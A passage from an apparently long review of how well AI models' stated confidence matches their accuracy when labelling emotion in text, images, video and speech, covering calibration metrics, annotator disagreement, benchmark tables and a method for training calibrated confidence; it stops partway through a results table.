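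Worded scales have a similar problem and may not measure the likelihood of being correct. Kotaprolu and colleagues' scale, for example, describes the evidence in a scene. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a better scale. Its prompt has the model rate how likely the answer is to be correct, using ten phrases that are each tied to a range, such as "Better than even" to 0.5–0.6 and "Almost certain" to 0.9–1.0.

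Confidence ratings depend on the format of the scale, even when the scale is clear. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares several formats, including a number from 0 to 100 and five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and concludes that stated confidence isn't a stable property of a model. A calibration result therefore applies only to the scale used to obtain it.

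### When annotators split three to two

All these measures require deciding which labels are right. For example, three people labelled the comment about the cancelled visa appointment sadness, and two labelled it anger. If the majority label counts as right, a model that answers sadness with 60% confidence looks underconfident, even though its confidence equals the share of people who chose sadness.

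Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, turn this into a general argument. They imagine a perfect model whose probability for each label equals the share of people who chose it. Its top label matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so it has a calibration error. Removing that error would make its probabilities differ from how people answered.

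They showed this on about 1,500 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The perfect model's ECE was 0.25, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa model's was 0.14. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities reduced its ECE to 0.03 but hardly brought them closer to the human answers. The pairs were selected from disputed cases, so the effect would be smaller in a dataset where people mostly agree, but emotion datasets such as GoEmotions contain a lot of disagreement.

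Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's distribution with the human one for each text. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and humans' shares for each label. If a model gives the visa comment 80% sadness, no anger and 20% fear, the differences from the human shares are 20, 40 and 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.40. They also compare the entropy of the two distributions and check whether the labels rank in the same order in both.

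Most projects have to save one label per text, and their users need to know which labels a reviewer would reject. A distance between distributions doesn't directly identify those labels. Calculating it also requires a probability for every label and several human answers per text, while a typical prompt returns one label and one number.

Both positions make sense once it is clear what event the confidence is supposed to predict. Suppose that 60% of all readers would choose sadness for a comment and 40% would choose anger:

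| What makes "sadness" right | Chance |
|---|---|
| One random reader chooses it | 60% |
| Most of 5 random readers choose it | 68% |
| Most of 100 random readers choose it | 97% |
| A reviewer sees the label and accepts it | Unknown, but probably above 60% |

If 60% of readers would choose sadness, a model that states 60% is exactly right about a single reader. Scored against the majority vote of five readers, it is off by 8 points, and against the vote of 100 readers, it is off by 37. Better reference labels therefore make this model look worse, which is the fault Baan and colleagues identified. But if the prompt asked for the chance that sadness wins the vote, 97% would be the right answer for 100 readers, and ECE would be a fair test.

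The last row is the hardest to estimate. A reviewer who would have chosen anger may still accept sadness, so the original annotators' votes don't show which labels a reviewer would reject. Predicting rejections requires showing reviewers the model's labels and recording which ones they reject.

### Stated confidence on general tasks in 2026

The broadest recent test of stated confidence is *Confidence Bench* by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words in well-known books and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. In the prompt, they asked for a probability from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options. With 28 emotions to choose from, a random guess would correspond to about 4.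 One person answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

The last column below is the Brier score each would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
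| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated confidence was clearly informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, where lower is better, but the tie is misleading because the score also rewards accuracy. Compared with giving the same confidence every time, the stated ratings lowered Claude's score by 43%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 28% and the human's by about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well with constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better.

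Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with 25% confidence. This reflects less badly on the models than ffrench-Constant and colleagues imply, because a model can easily get a low Brier score by being wrong most of the time and reporting low confidence. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, still scored better than it would have with constant confidence.

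Michael and colleagues tested 11 slightly older models, including GPT-4o, and published their analysis plan in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. This average gap combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

One set of questions was designed to vary only in difficulty. The models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34% on average and the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81% and the true chance was 92%. Michael and colleagues attribute this to noise, because confidence that only loosely follows the chance of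 being right changes less than accuracy does when the questions get harder.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this set, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models. GPT-4o always stated its confidence as a multiple of 5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, did so only 18% of the time. If the same pattern holds for emotion labels, models should be most overconfident with long label sets and ambiguous texts, where they match the reference labels least often.

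## What calibration tests of emotion labels have found

Few researchers have checked whether a model's confidence in an emotion label matches its accuracy. The largest check so far is in Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 comparison of 19 language models. Each model gave each CARER tweet a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

### Six emotions, nineteen models

Claude Opus 5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.137 on these tweets, GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.279 and Mistral Medium 3.5 had 0.425. In the table below, "constant confidence" again means using the model's overall accuracy as its confidence for every tweet. The last column shows roughly the Brier score each model would get if researchers corrected the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

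| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | With constant confidence | After correcting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.8% | 0.137 | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.221 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8% | 0.182 | 0.260 | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.6% | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.0% | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.8% | 0.363 | 0.357 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
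| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 45.8% | 0.425 | 0.417 | 0.248 | 0.236 |

The models mostly stated confidence between 70% and 95%, but their accuracy was around 50%, so they must have been overconfident. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

Accuracy explains only part of the difference in calibration error between models. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the same share of the reference labels, but Gemini's expected calibration error was twice as high. Gemini's average confidence was about 86%, and Sonnet's was about 68%.

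None of the six models had a better Brier score than it would have had by giving every label the same confidence, though Opus 5 came close. This is mostly because the overall level of the scores was off, which researchers can correct. Correcting the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group of scores lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, after which every model in the table beats constant confidence. The improvement over constant confidence is only about 5% to 10%, or perhaps slightly more because the gap may vary between groups. On the general questions in *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence beat constant confidence by 43% without any correction. The confidence scores on the tweets therefore give only a little information about which labels are wrong.

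Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 also differ more in calibration than in discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw scores were much further from its accuracy, but after the correction its scores are about as informative as Opus 5's.

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. Its ECE on the tweets was 0.281, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Jev gave at least 90% confidence on 45% of the tweets, and 70.5% of those labels matched the reference.

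### How much of the gap comes from the hashtags

Wrong reference labels make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model names the right emotion 80% of the time and states 80% confidence, but a quarter of the reference labels are wrong. With six emotions, the model will match the reference on about 61% of the texts: 60% where both are right, and 1% where both have the same wrong label. The model will therefore appear overconfident by 19 points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

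CARER is especially exposed to this problem because its labels come from hashtags that the models never see. By the same calculation, if about one hashtag in five gave the wrong emotion, Opus 5 would be well calibrated on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol would still be overconfident by about 17 points. More than a third of the hashtags would have to be wrong to explain all of Sol's overconfidence, and about half to explain Mistral's. These figures assume that the models' mistakes are unrelated to errors in the hashtags, which is only roughly true.

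Two small open decision models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, had ECEs of 0.043 and 0.049 on the same tweets. The larger one reached a macro-F1 of 81.0, against 61.9 for Opus 5, but on figurative language it scored 40.2 and Opus 5 scored 92.0. A model that small is unlikely to be better than Opus 5 at reading emotion, and it was probably trained on tweets from this public collection or a similar one. Good calibration on CARER may therefore reflect familiarity with the dataset's hashtags more than an ability to tell which tweets are hard to interpret.

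Human labels are a better standard, but some texts have no clear right answer. Niu and colleagues asked evaluators whether they could confidently describe the emotion in texts where GPT-4 and the human labels differed. The evaluators answered yes 74% of the time, no 18.2% and maybe 7.7%.

A well-calibrated model would state lower confidence on texts that people disagree about. Ibrahim and Zaki could test this only on politeness, the one task for which they had each annotator's scores. For six models, including Opus 5, they compared stated confidence on 498 requests with how widely five people's ratings of each request varied. The correlations were close to zero (0.14 at most), and in the only significant ones, the models were slightly more confident when people disagreed more. Judging politeness requires reading tone in a similar way to judging emotion, though politeness is not itself an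 emotion.

### Two kinds of confidence on EmoScene

Kotaprolu and colleagues used open models, so they could compare stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before answering yes or no. The token-based score was the higher of the probabilities of yes and no.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
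|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 0.400 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 0.370 | 0.163 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 83% | 0.090 | 0.164 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 0.118 | 0.232 |

The token probabilities were too high throughout. Their averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.998 across the six smaller models, whose accuracy was 71% to 84%. Some of this overconfidence may come from the reasoning the models wrote before each answer, but Kotaprolu and colleagues report no calibration results for their prompt without reasoning.

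These probabilities were still informative for at least two of the models. Kotaprolu and colleagues sorted the scenes into quarters by token confidence and counted how many of the eight answers their correction for emotions that occur together improved. In the least confident quarter, the correction fixed an average of 1.06 more answers per scene than it made wrong for Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.49 more for Gemma-2-2B. In the most confident quarter, the gains were 0.03 and 0.05. Part of this pattern arises because the correction changes uncertain answers more easily, but it could not have produced a net gain if those answers had been mostly right. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the gain was close to zero in every quarter.

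For some models, stated confidence was instead too low. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B, which got 84% of its answers right, and 0.43 for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 76% right. Kotaprolu and colleagues take the contrast with the token probabilities as a sign that the stated rating does not accurately reflect the model's internal probabilities.

The wording of their scale may partly explain this. A score of 1 means there are almost no clues about the emotion, and a 5 means the emotion is explicit or the evidence is completely clear, so a model may correctly rule out an emotion with high confidence and still give a 1.

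The effect could be very large. The average scene has 1.77 emotions out of eight, so about 78% of the right answers are no. Imagine an annotator that answers every question correctly and follows the scale literally, giving a 1 with every no and a 5 with every yes. If researchers divide the ratings by 5, its average confidence is:

0.78 × 0.2 + 0.22 × 1.0 ≈ 0.38

Its accuracy is 100%, so its ECE would be about 0.62, worse than any model in the study. (Kotaprolu and colleagues do not explain how they converted the ratings. If they turned a 1 into 0 instead of 0.2, the ECE would be 0.78.)

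This is only a possible explanation. Mistral-Nemo's ratings on the same scale were close to its accuracy, so at least some models must have treated the scale as a measure of certainty. The words "completely clear" could also describe a confident no. A simple check would be to calculate calibration separately for yes and no answers. If the scale caused the low ratings, they should be mostly on correct no answers. If they are spread evenly over both, the models were underconfident.

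### Confidence in numerical ratings

Confidence can also apply to a rating, such as how pleasant a sentence sounds. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested this kind of confidence on 14 kinds of rating, including EmoBank's valence, arousal and dominance. They counted a rating as right if it was within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and asked the model how likely its rating was to be right.

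Averaged over all 14, GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated most strongly with the human ones (0.61), but its ECE was 0.466. GPT-5-nano had a lower correlation (0.50) but also a lower ECE (0.342), so the model that ranks texts best isn't necessarily the one whose confidence is closest to its accuracy.

On smaller samples from four datasets, including EmoBank, Wang and colleagues also estimated confidence from the share of a model's repeated ratings that fell close together. This estimate had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence for seven of the eight models. For GPT-5-mini, the ECE was 0.654 using repeated ratings and 0.466 using stated confidence. The error was probably higher because a model's ratings of the same sentence rarely differ by much, so they nearly always agree within the allowed distance, even when they are all far from the human rating.

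Token probabilities had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on the four open models, from 0.180 to 0.228, while stated confidence had 0.425 to 0.540. This is weaker evidence for token probabilities than it seems. They measure how likely the model was to write an exact number, not how likely the rating is to be close enough. A model that rates a sentence 65 may also assign some probability to 60 and 70, so the probability of "65" is naturally modest. When most ratings miss, a modest probability matches their low accuracy better than a higher confidence score would.

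Wang and colleagues then corrected the scores using labelled texts. One method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. It reduced the ECE for stated confidence from 0.389 to 0.026 for a small DeepSeek model, and to similar levels for other models. The researchers warn that Platt scaling bunches the scores around the average accuracy, so the scores no longer help to tell one rating from another. They prefer temperature scaling, which leaves the scores more spread out.

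Platt scaling did better on their own Brier scores, however. For the DeepSeek model's stated confidence, it lowered the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.157, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.250. If a model's confidence is only weakly related to whether its ratings are right, an accurate correction has to make the scores nearly equal, and the bunching reflects how little information the original scores contained.

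### Confidence as a tiebreaker

In their study of GPT-4 and crowd-enVent, Ruder and colleagues used stated confidence to break ties. When five runs tied on an appraisal rating, they chose the value whose runs had stated the highest average confidence. This raised the average error slightly, from 1.12 with an essentially random choice to 1.15. Using human confidence to break ties between the five human readers also raised the error, from 0.99 to 1.06, with increases for 20 of the 21 appraisals.

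Only 9% of GPT-4's ratings were tied, so even a good tiebreaker could not have changed the average much. But if the figures are ordinary average errors, a rise of 0.03 across all ratings means that the tied ones were off by about a third of a point more, on average, than with a random choice. Among the human ratings, 22% were tied, and the increase per tied rating was almost the same.

Neither GPT-4 nor the human readers rated their confidence in each appraisal. GPT-4 gave one confidence rating for all 21 appraisals together, which can't show whether it was surer about how sudden an event was or about who caused it. The readers rated their confidence in the emotion label. This explains why confidence didn't help, but not why it did harm. One possible reason is that confident annotators choose the ends of the scale more often, where a wrong rating tends to be further off.

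In a later set of runs, Ruder and colleagues used GPT-4's confidence in its emotion label to break ties in the appraisals, and the results were almost identical to those from breaking ties at random. As with intensity, these results don't show whether the score predicts a correct emotion label, because they don't report accuracy at each confidence level.

### The missing test of GPT-4o

Researchers have often used GPT-4o to annotate emotion, but there seems to be no published test of its stated confidence on emotion labels in text. The closest evidence comes from other judgements about language.

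*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) had GPT-4o label politeness, stance and political bias zero-shot, then asked for its confidence in a second step. Its labels agreed moderately with those of human annotators (kappas of 0.39, 0.57 and 0.43). Labels with higher confidence were more often right on all three tasks. The paper describes the scores as calibrated, but this result shows only that they help separate right labels from wrong ones, because confidence could rise with accuracy and still be 20 points too high at every level.

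In *Says Who?* (2024), GPT-4o identified whose point of view a literary passage takes. Its average stated confidence was 95.0% and its F1 score was 84.8, which suggests it was overconfident by roughly ten points, although F1 is not the same as accuracy. Its confidence was slightly lower on passages that other signs suggested were difficult.

A worded confidence scale gave less information. *Using LLMs to Establish Implicit User Sentiment of Software Desirability* (2024) had GPT-4o score how positive the feedback from 50 users was and rate its own confidence as high, medium or low. On average, it chose high for 42 users, medium for eight and low for none. Claude 3.5 chose low for 11. When GPT-4o scored 250 single words with the users' explanations, it chose high for 200, medium for 47 and low for three. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*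 (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose high for 32 of the 50 users and medium for 17.

Two of the 2024 paper's examples suggest that these confidence words may describe the feedback more than the chance of an error. GPT-4o scored clearly negative feedback at 0.09 with high confidence, but the reference score was 0.20. It scored mixed feedback at an average of 0.54 with medium confidence, and the reference score was 0.50, so the medium-confidence score was more accurate. Two examples are weak evidence, but mixed feelings are easy to confuse with uncertainty about a score, just as intensity is easy to confuse with confidence.

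The evidence on the original GPT-4 is less favorable. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) tested GPT-4's stated confidence and token probabilities on hate speech, another task on which annotators often disagree. Both did worse than a simple baseline, the probabilities of a classifier trained on majority labels. Later work on emotion and stated confidence includes *EmoCaliber* (2025), but that model labels images.

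### The same model on different tasks

Models are usually overconfident in these tests. The main exception, stated confidence on EmoScene, may be partly due to its scale. The degree of overconfidence depends on the task as well as the model, so good calibration on one task may not carry over to another.

Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis covered 15 tasks, including emotion, humor, misinformation and political ideology. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 for Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. These are very good results, since with about 500 texts per task even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.04 by chance. They depend somewhat on the method, however. Sorting the answers into groups of equal size raised Opus 5's median to 0.089 and Sonnet 5's to 0.156. GPT-5.6 Sol had a median of 0.233 and GPT-5.6 Luna had 0.333,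 the highest of the 19 models.

At least 18 of the 19 models had a higher ECE on the emotion tweets than their own median. Calibration was far worse on the empathy task, in which the models read 498 replies from peer-support conversations and judged whether the supporter explored the other person's experience strongly, weakly or not at all. Each answer was right for a third of the replies, so the models' accuracy of 34% to 39% was barely above guessing. Every model had an ECE of at least 0.48.

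Adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average stated confidence, if a model was overconfident at every level:

| Model | Emotion: accuracy | Emotion: confidence | Empathy: accuracy | Empathy: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 76% | 39% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 37% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 82% | 37% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 86% | 39% | 97% |
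| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 46% | 88% | 35% | 99% |

All five models were more confident on empathy, where they were less accurate. Michael and colleagues used noise to explain why confidence changes too little as questions get harder, but noise can't explain confidence rising as accuracy falls.

More likely, the models consistently applied a different standard from the annotators'. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled about 84% of the replies as having no exploration, although that was right for only a third. Random errors in the reference labels can't account for this, because a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 71.6 on the task in 2023. The models could probably do similarly well with better instructions, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed closely with experts on a similar question when Kumar and colleagues put worked examples in its prompt. A model's confidence can therefore be high when a label clearly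 follows from the standard it applied, even if the annotators' standard gives a different label.

The same could happen with emotion labels that have a special meaning, such as "trust" in EmoScene, and correcting the scores on other tasks would not reveal the problem. Ibrahim and Zaki used three pilot tasks to fit each model's temperature correction, which pulls overconfident scores toward 50%, and applied it to the other 15 tasks. The correction lowered Llama 4 Scout's median ECE from 0.312 to 0.060 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.233 to 0.127, but raised Opus 5's from 0.066 to 0.086.

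Sol's stated confidence averaged 82% on the emotion tweets. Its correction lowers a score of 82% to 60%, reasonably close to Sol's accuracy of 54%. On empathy, Sol's confidence averaged 99%, which the correction lowers to 77%, but only 37% of those labels were right. This kind of correction cannot lower a score from above 50% to below 50%, so it could never have brought Sol's confidence on empathy down to its accuracy. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking confidence against a small labelled sample for each new concept researchers want to measure.

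## Labelling emotion in faces, images and speech

Photographs and recordings carry evidence that a transcript leaves out, such as a smile or a raised voice, but they also add ways for a label to be wrong. People smile out of politeness and keep a straight face when furious, so their faces don't always show what they feel. Many research photographs show actors posing an emotion on request, so the reference label records the emotion they were asked to show rather than one they felt. Many models accept only still images, so researchers have to choose frames from a video and can miss an expression that appears just before or after them.

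People disagree about faces as well as texts. For *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) had 203 people act out 40 emojis on video, transferred their movements to synthetic faces to protect their privacy, and collected about 30 judgements for each of 2,111 videos. Agreement on the best label was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.305), even though each video had a short list of labels and the annotators were all from one university and mostly about 20 years old. Azari and colleagues also found that giving a model different personas, such as an unfriendly and dominant one, changed how it read the same face and helped it reproduce more of the human variation.

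### Everyday video

Zhang and Fu (2025), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Facial Emotion Annotation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini label 2,339 one- to two-second clips of daily life. They took five frames from each clip (the first, the last and three evenly spaced between them) and tried four ways of using them. They also merged the seven labels into negative, neutral and positive groups.

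| Use of the five frames | Requests per clip | Accuracy, seven labels | Accuracy, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score each frame separately | 5 | 38% | 57% |
| Take a majority vote | 5 | 40% | 59% |
| Take a vote that ignores neutral unless all five frames are neutral | 5 | 41% | 65% |
| Join the frames into one image | 1 | 46% | 65% |

(Zhang and Fu's text gives higher figures for some of the votes, but their full results support these.)

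Voting added little, probably because frames from the same second or two look alike and lead the model to make the same mistake. Ignoring neutral helped the model find happy clips but cut its recall for neutral ones from 43% to 18%. Joining the frames worked best with seven labels, perhaps because the model could see how the expression changed.

The joined image also needs only one request per clip. Zhang and Fu paid about $100 for roughly 11,000 images, or just under a cent each. At that price, labelling five separate frames per clip would cost about $105 for the whole set, and labelling every frame would cost around $800. Using one joined image per clip would bring the total to about $20, if a joined image costs no more than a single frame.

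Merging the seven emotion labels into three helped less than the rise in accuracy from 46% to 65% suggests. Zhang and Fu compare the 65% with random guessing, which would get 33%, but a model that always answered "negative" would get 56%, because 56% of the clips are negative. The reported precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.32 with seven labels and 0.37 with three. Merging also counts surprise as positive, which is wrong when the surprise is unpleasant.

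These are the results for each emotion with joined frames:

| Emotion | Clips | Recall | Precision | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 640 | 37% | 64% | 0.6 |
| Sad | 501 | 71% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Happy | 483 | 62% | 79% | 0.8 |
| Neutral | 461 | 28% | 31% | 0.9 |
| Fear | 138 | 22% | 23% | 1.0 |
| Surprise | 85 | 13% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Disgust | 31 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |

GPT-4o-mini labelled about 910 clips sad, while the human annotators labelled 501 sad, and most of the model's sad labels were wrong. It labelled about the right number of clips fearful, but found only 22% of the fearful clips.

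Even so, GPT-4o-mini did about as well as 16 networks that earlier researchers had trained on this dataset. The best of these had an accuracy of 46.9%, and their average was 39.0%. Evidently, either the clips are hard for trained systems too or their labels are unreliable.

### Posed photographs

GPT-4o did far better on photographs of actors. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* (2025) tested it on 672 pictures of 43 actors from the standard NimStim set. GPT-4o was 86% accurate, with a kappa of 0.83, according to eMHIC's summary of the study, *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* Gemini 2.0 reached 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. GPT-4o and Gemini matched human performance overall. Fear was the hardest emotion to identify, and the models mistook it for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases.

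The 40-point gap between the two studies has several possible causes. Zhang and Fu used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each of their clips had one label, which was applied to every frame, including any where the expression had not yet appeared. The actors in NimStim's photographs were trying to make one emotion easy to recognise. NimStim has also been available for years, so some of its pictures may have been in the models' training data.

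*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* found that both people and facial-analysis software recognised posed expressions better than spontaneous ones, and the difference was larger for people. But posing can't explain all the differences in performance between datasets. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, models averaged about 74% on two sets of clear, controlled pictures, 44% on RAVDESS and 36% on CREMA-D, although the last two also consist of acted performances. The models recognised happy faces best and sometimes failed to detect any fear, disgust or anger.

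A model can outscore the average person and still do worse than a panel of people. *Collective and Augmented Intelligence Outperform Artificial Intelligence on Emotion Recognition Tests* tested GPT-4o on photographs that show only the area around the eyes. GPT-4o beat people on average, but pooled answers from groups of people beat pooled answers from GPT-4o. Pooling probably helped GPT-4o less because its repeated answers share many mistakes. Combining human and GPT-4o answers worked better than using either alone.

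### Film dialogue

A single correct label suits a posed photograph better than a conversation, where several emotions are often plausible. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model in dynamic social interaction*, therefore compared probabilities. They took 149 lines of dialogue from 15 Chinese films and compared how people and GPT-4 with vision spread their answers over 16 emotions. GPT-4 worked from images only, text only or both. These are some of the average probabilities:

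| Emotion | People | GPT-4, images only | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 11% | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Concentration | 12% | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| Confusion | 9% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Doubt | 6% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| Contentment | 3% | 8% | 6% | 7% |

GPT-4 gave too little probability to anger and too much to doubt and confusion, whether it used images, text or both. Across all 16 emotions, its differences from the human averages totalled about 47 percentage points with images only, 34 with text only and 32 with both. Most of the useful evidence therefore seems to have been in the text. The images mainly helped with concentration, which people often show in their faces without mentioning it.

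In a separate task, people and GPT-4 predicted emotions instead of recognising them. People gave surprise an average of 13%, while GPT-4 gave it 5% with both images and text.

Like label counts, these averages don't show whether GPT-4 assigned anger to the right lines. Its probabilities for anger varied less from line to line than people's did (a standard deviation of 11 points with both images and text, compared with 17 for people), so it may have missed some scenes that people found clearly angry.

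### Speech

*Beyond Text* tested models on IEMOCAP, about 12 hours of conversations performed by pairs of actors. Software measured each line's volume, pitch and speaking rate, along with how much each varied, and converted the measurements into phrases such as "moderate volume with high variation". The models received this description, the text of the line and up to 12 earlier lines, but no audio. They then rated the line's valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 5.

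The study scored the ratings with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which lowers the ordinary correlation, r, if the model's ratings have the wrong level or spread:

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's ratings, and m₂ and s₂ are the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. If people rate four lines 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is only 0.71.

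| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Earlier network trained on sound and text | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among the annotators (alpha) | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The annotators agreed fairly well on valence but poorly on arousal and dominance, and no better on the emotion labels (0.28). *Beyond Text* argues that this disagreement limits what a model can achieve, because the models' scores rank in the same order as the annotators' agreement.

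The earlier network scored 0.74 for arousal on the same collection, which is strong evidence that noisy ratings aren't what held GPT-5-mini to 0.39, even if the two studies divided the data somewhat differently. Averaging several people's ratings also makes the reference scores less noisy. A better explanation is that the written descriptions lose most of what a voice conveys about arousal, a possibility *Beyond Text* mentions among its limitations.

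Models that receive the sound can match people at recognising emotion from tone of voice, though people find the task hard too. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini models on acted recordings of voices and silent body movements. On tone of voice, people were right 45% of the time, compared with 47% for Gemini 2 Pro and 45% for Gemini 2 Flash. People did better than the models on gestures, with 77% correct compared with 71% for Pro and 65% for Flash. Both models were already old when the study appeared in September 2026.

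People recognised positive and negative gestures about equally well (76% and 77%), but Gemini 2 Pro recognised 85% of the positive ones and only 59% of the negative ones. Piterman and colleagues call this a positivity bias. Judging by the percentages, the model labelled each clip about 20 times, but there were only 14 positive and 20 negative clips, so the size of the gap is less certain than the number of answers suggests. No model recognised hurt from gestures. The positivity bias is the opposite of the bias on Reddit comments, where most models added more negative labels than positive ones, so researchers can't apply a correction for text to video.

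### Training a model to state its confidence

Some studies examine the emotion a picture evokes in the viewer, which may have nothing to do with a face. GPT-4 can rate such pictures well without training for the task. In *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (2025), its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal.

Naming the emotion is harder, and untrained models are badly overconfident about it. The researchers behind *EmoCaliber* trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to state better confidence scores in three stages:

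1. **Reasoning.** They fine-tuned the model on about 86,000 pictures with written reasoning that covers the main objects, any people, the setting and how these interact, and then reaches a label. Another model wrote the reasoning after seeing the correct label, and GPT-5 removed bad examples.
2. **Stating confidence.** The model labelled about 43,000 new pictures. A formula gave each answer a target confidence, and the researchers trained the model to write that number after its answer.
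3. **Calibration.** On another 14,000 pictures, the model received rewards for correct labels, the right format and accurate confidence.

The formula in the second stage uses p, the average token probability over the whole response, and d, the distance between the chosen emotion and the correct one, which runs from 0 to 0.5:

target if right = 0.5 × (1 + p)

target if wrong = 0.5 − d × p

If p is 0.9, a right answer gets a target of 0.95. A wrong answer gets 0.41 if the emotions are close (d = 0.1), such as contentment for amusement, but 0.05 if they are as far apart as possible. A near miss is still wrong but gets a target of almost 0.5, so these targets are not true probabilities of being right, and a model that learned them would tend to be overconfident.

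The third stage works against this with a confidence reward of log(c) for a right label and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong label gets a reward of −3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, but only −0.9 at 0.60.

The training method was fragile. The researchers also tried a reward based on the Brier score, which in theory encourages honest confidence just as well. They also tried dividing rewards by how much they vary among several answers to the same picture, which is the usual practice but can magnify tiny differences. The Brier score was 0.43 to 0.45 with either choice, and fell to 0.23 only when they used neither.

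These are the results on 4,000 new pictures from the same collections as the training data, with between 7 and 25 emotions to choose from:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, zero-shot | 40.7% | 0.492 | 0.482 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 43.2% | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.69 |
| After the second stage | 54.0% | 0.147 | 0.239 | Not reported |
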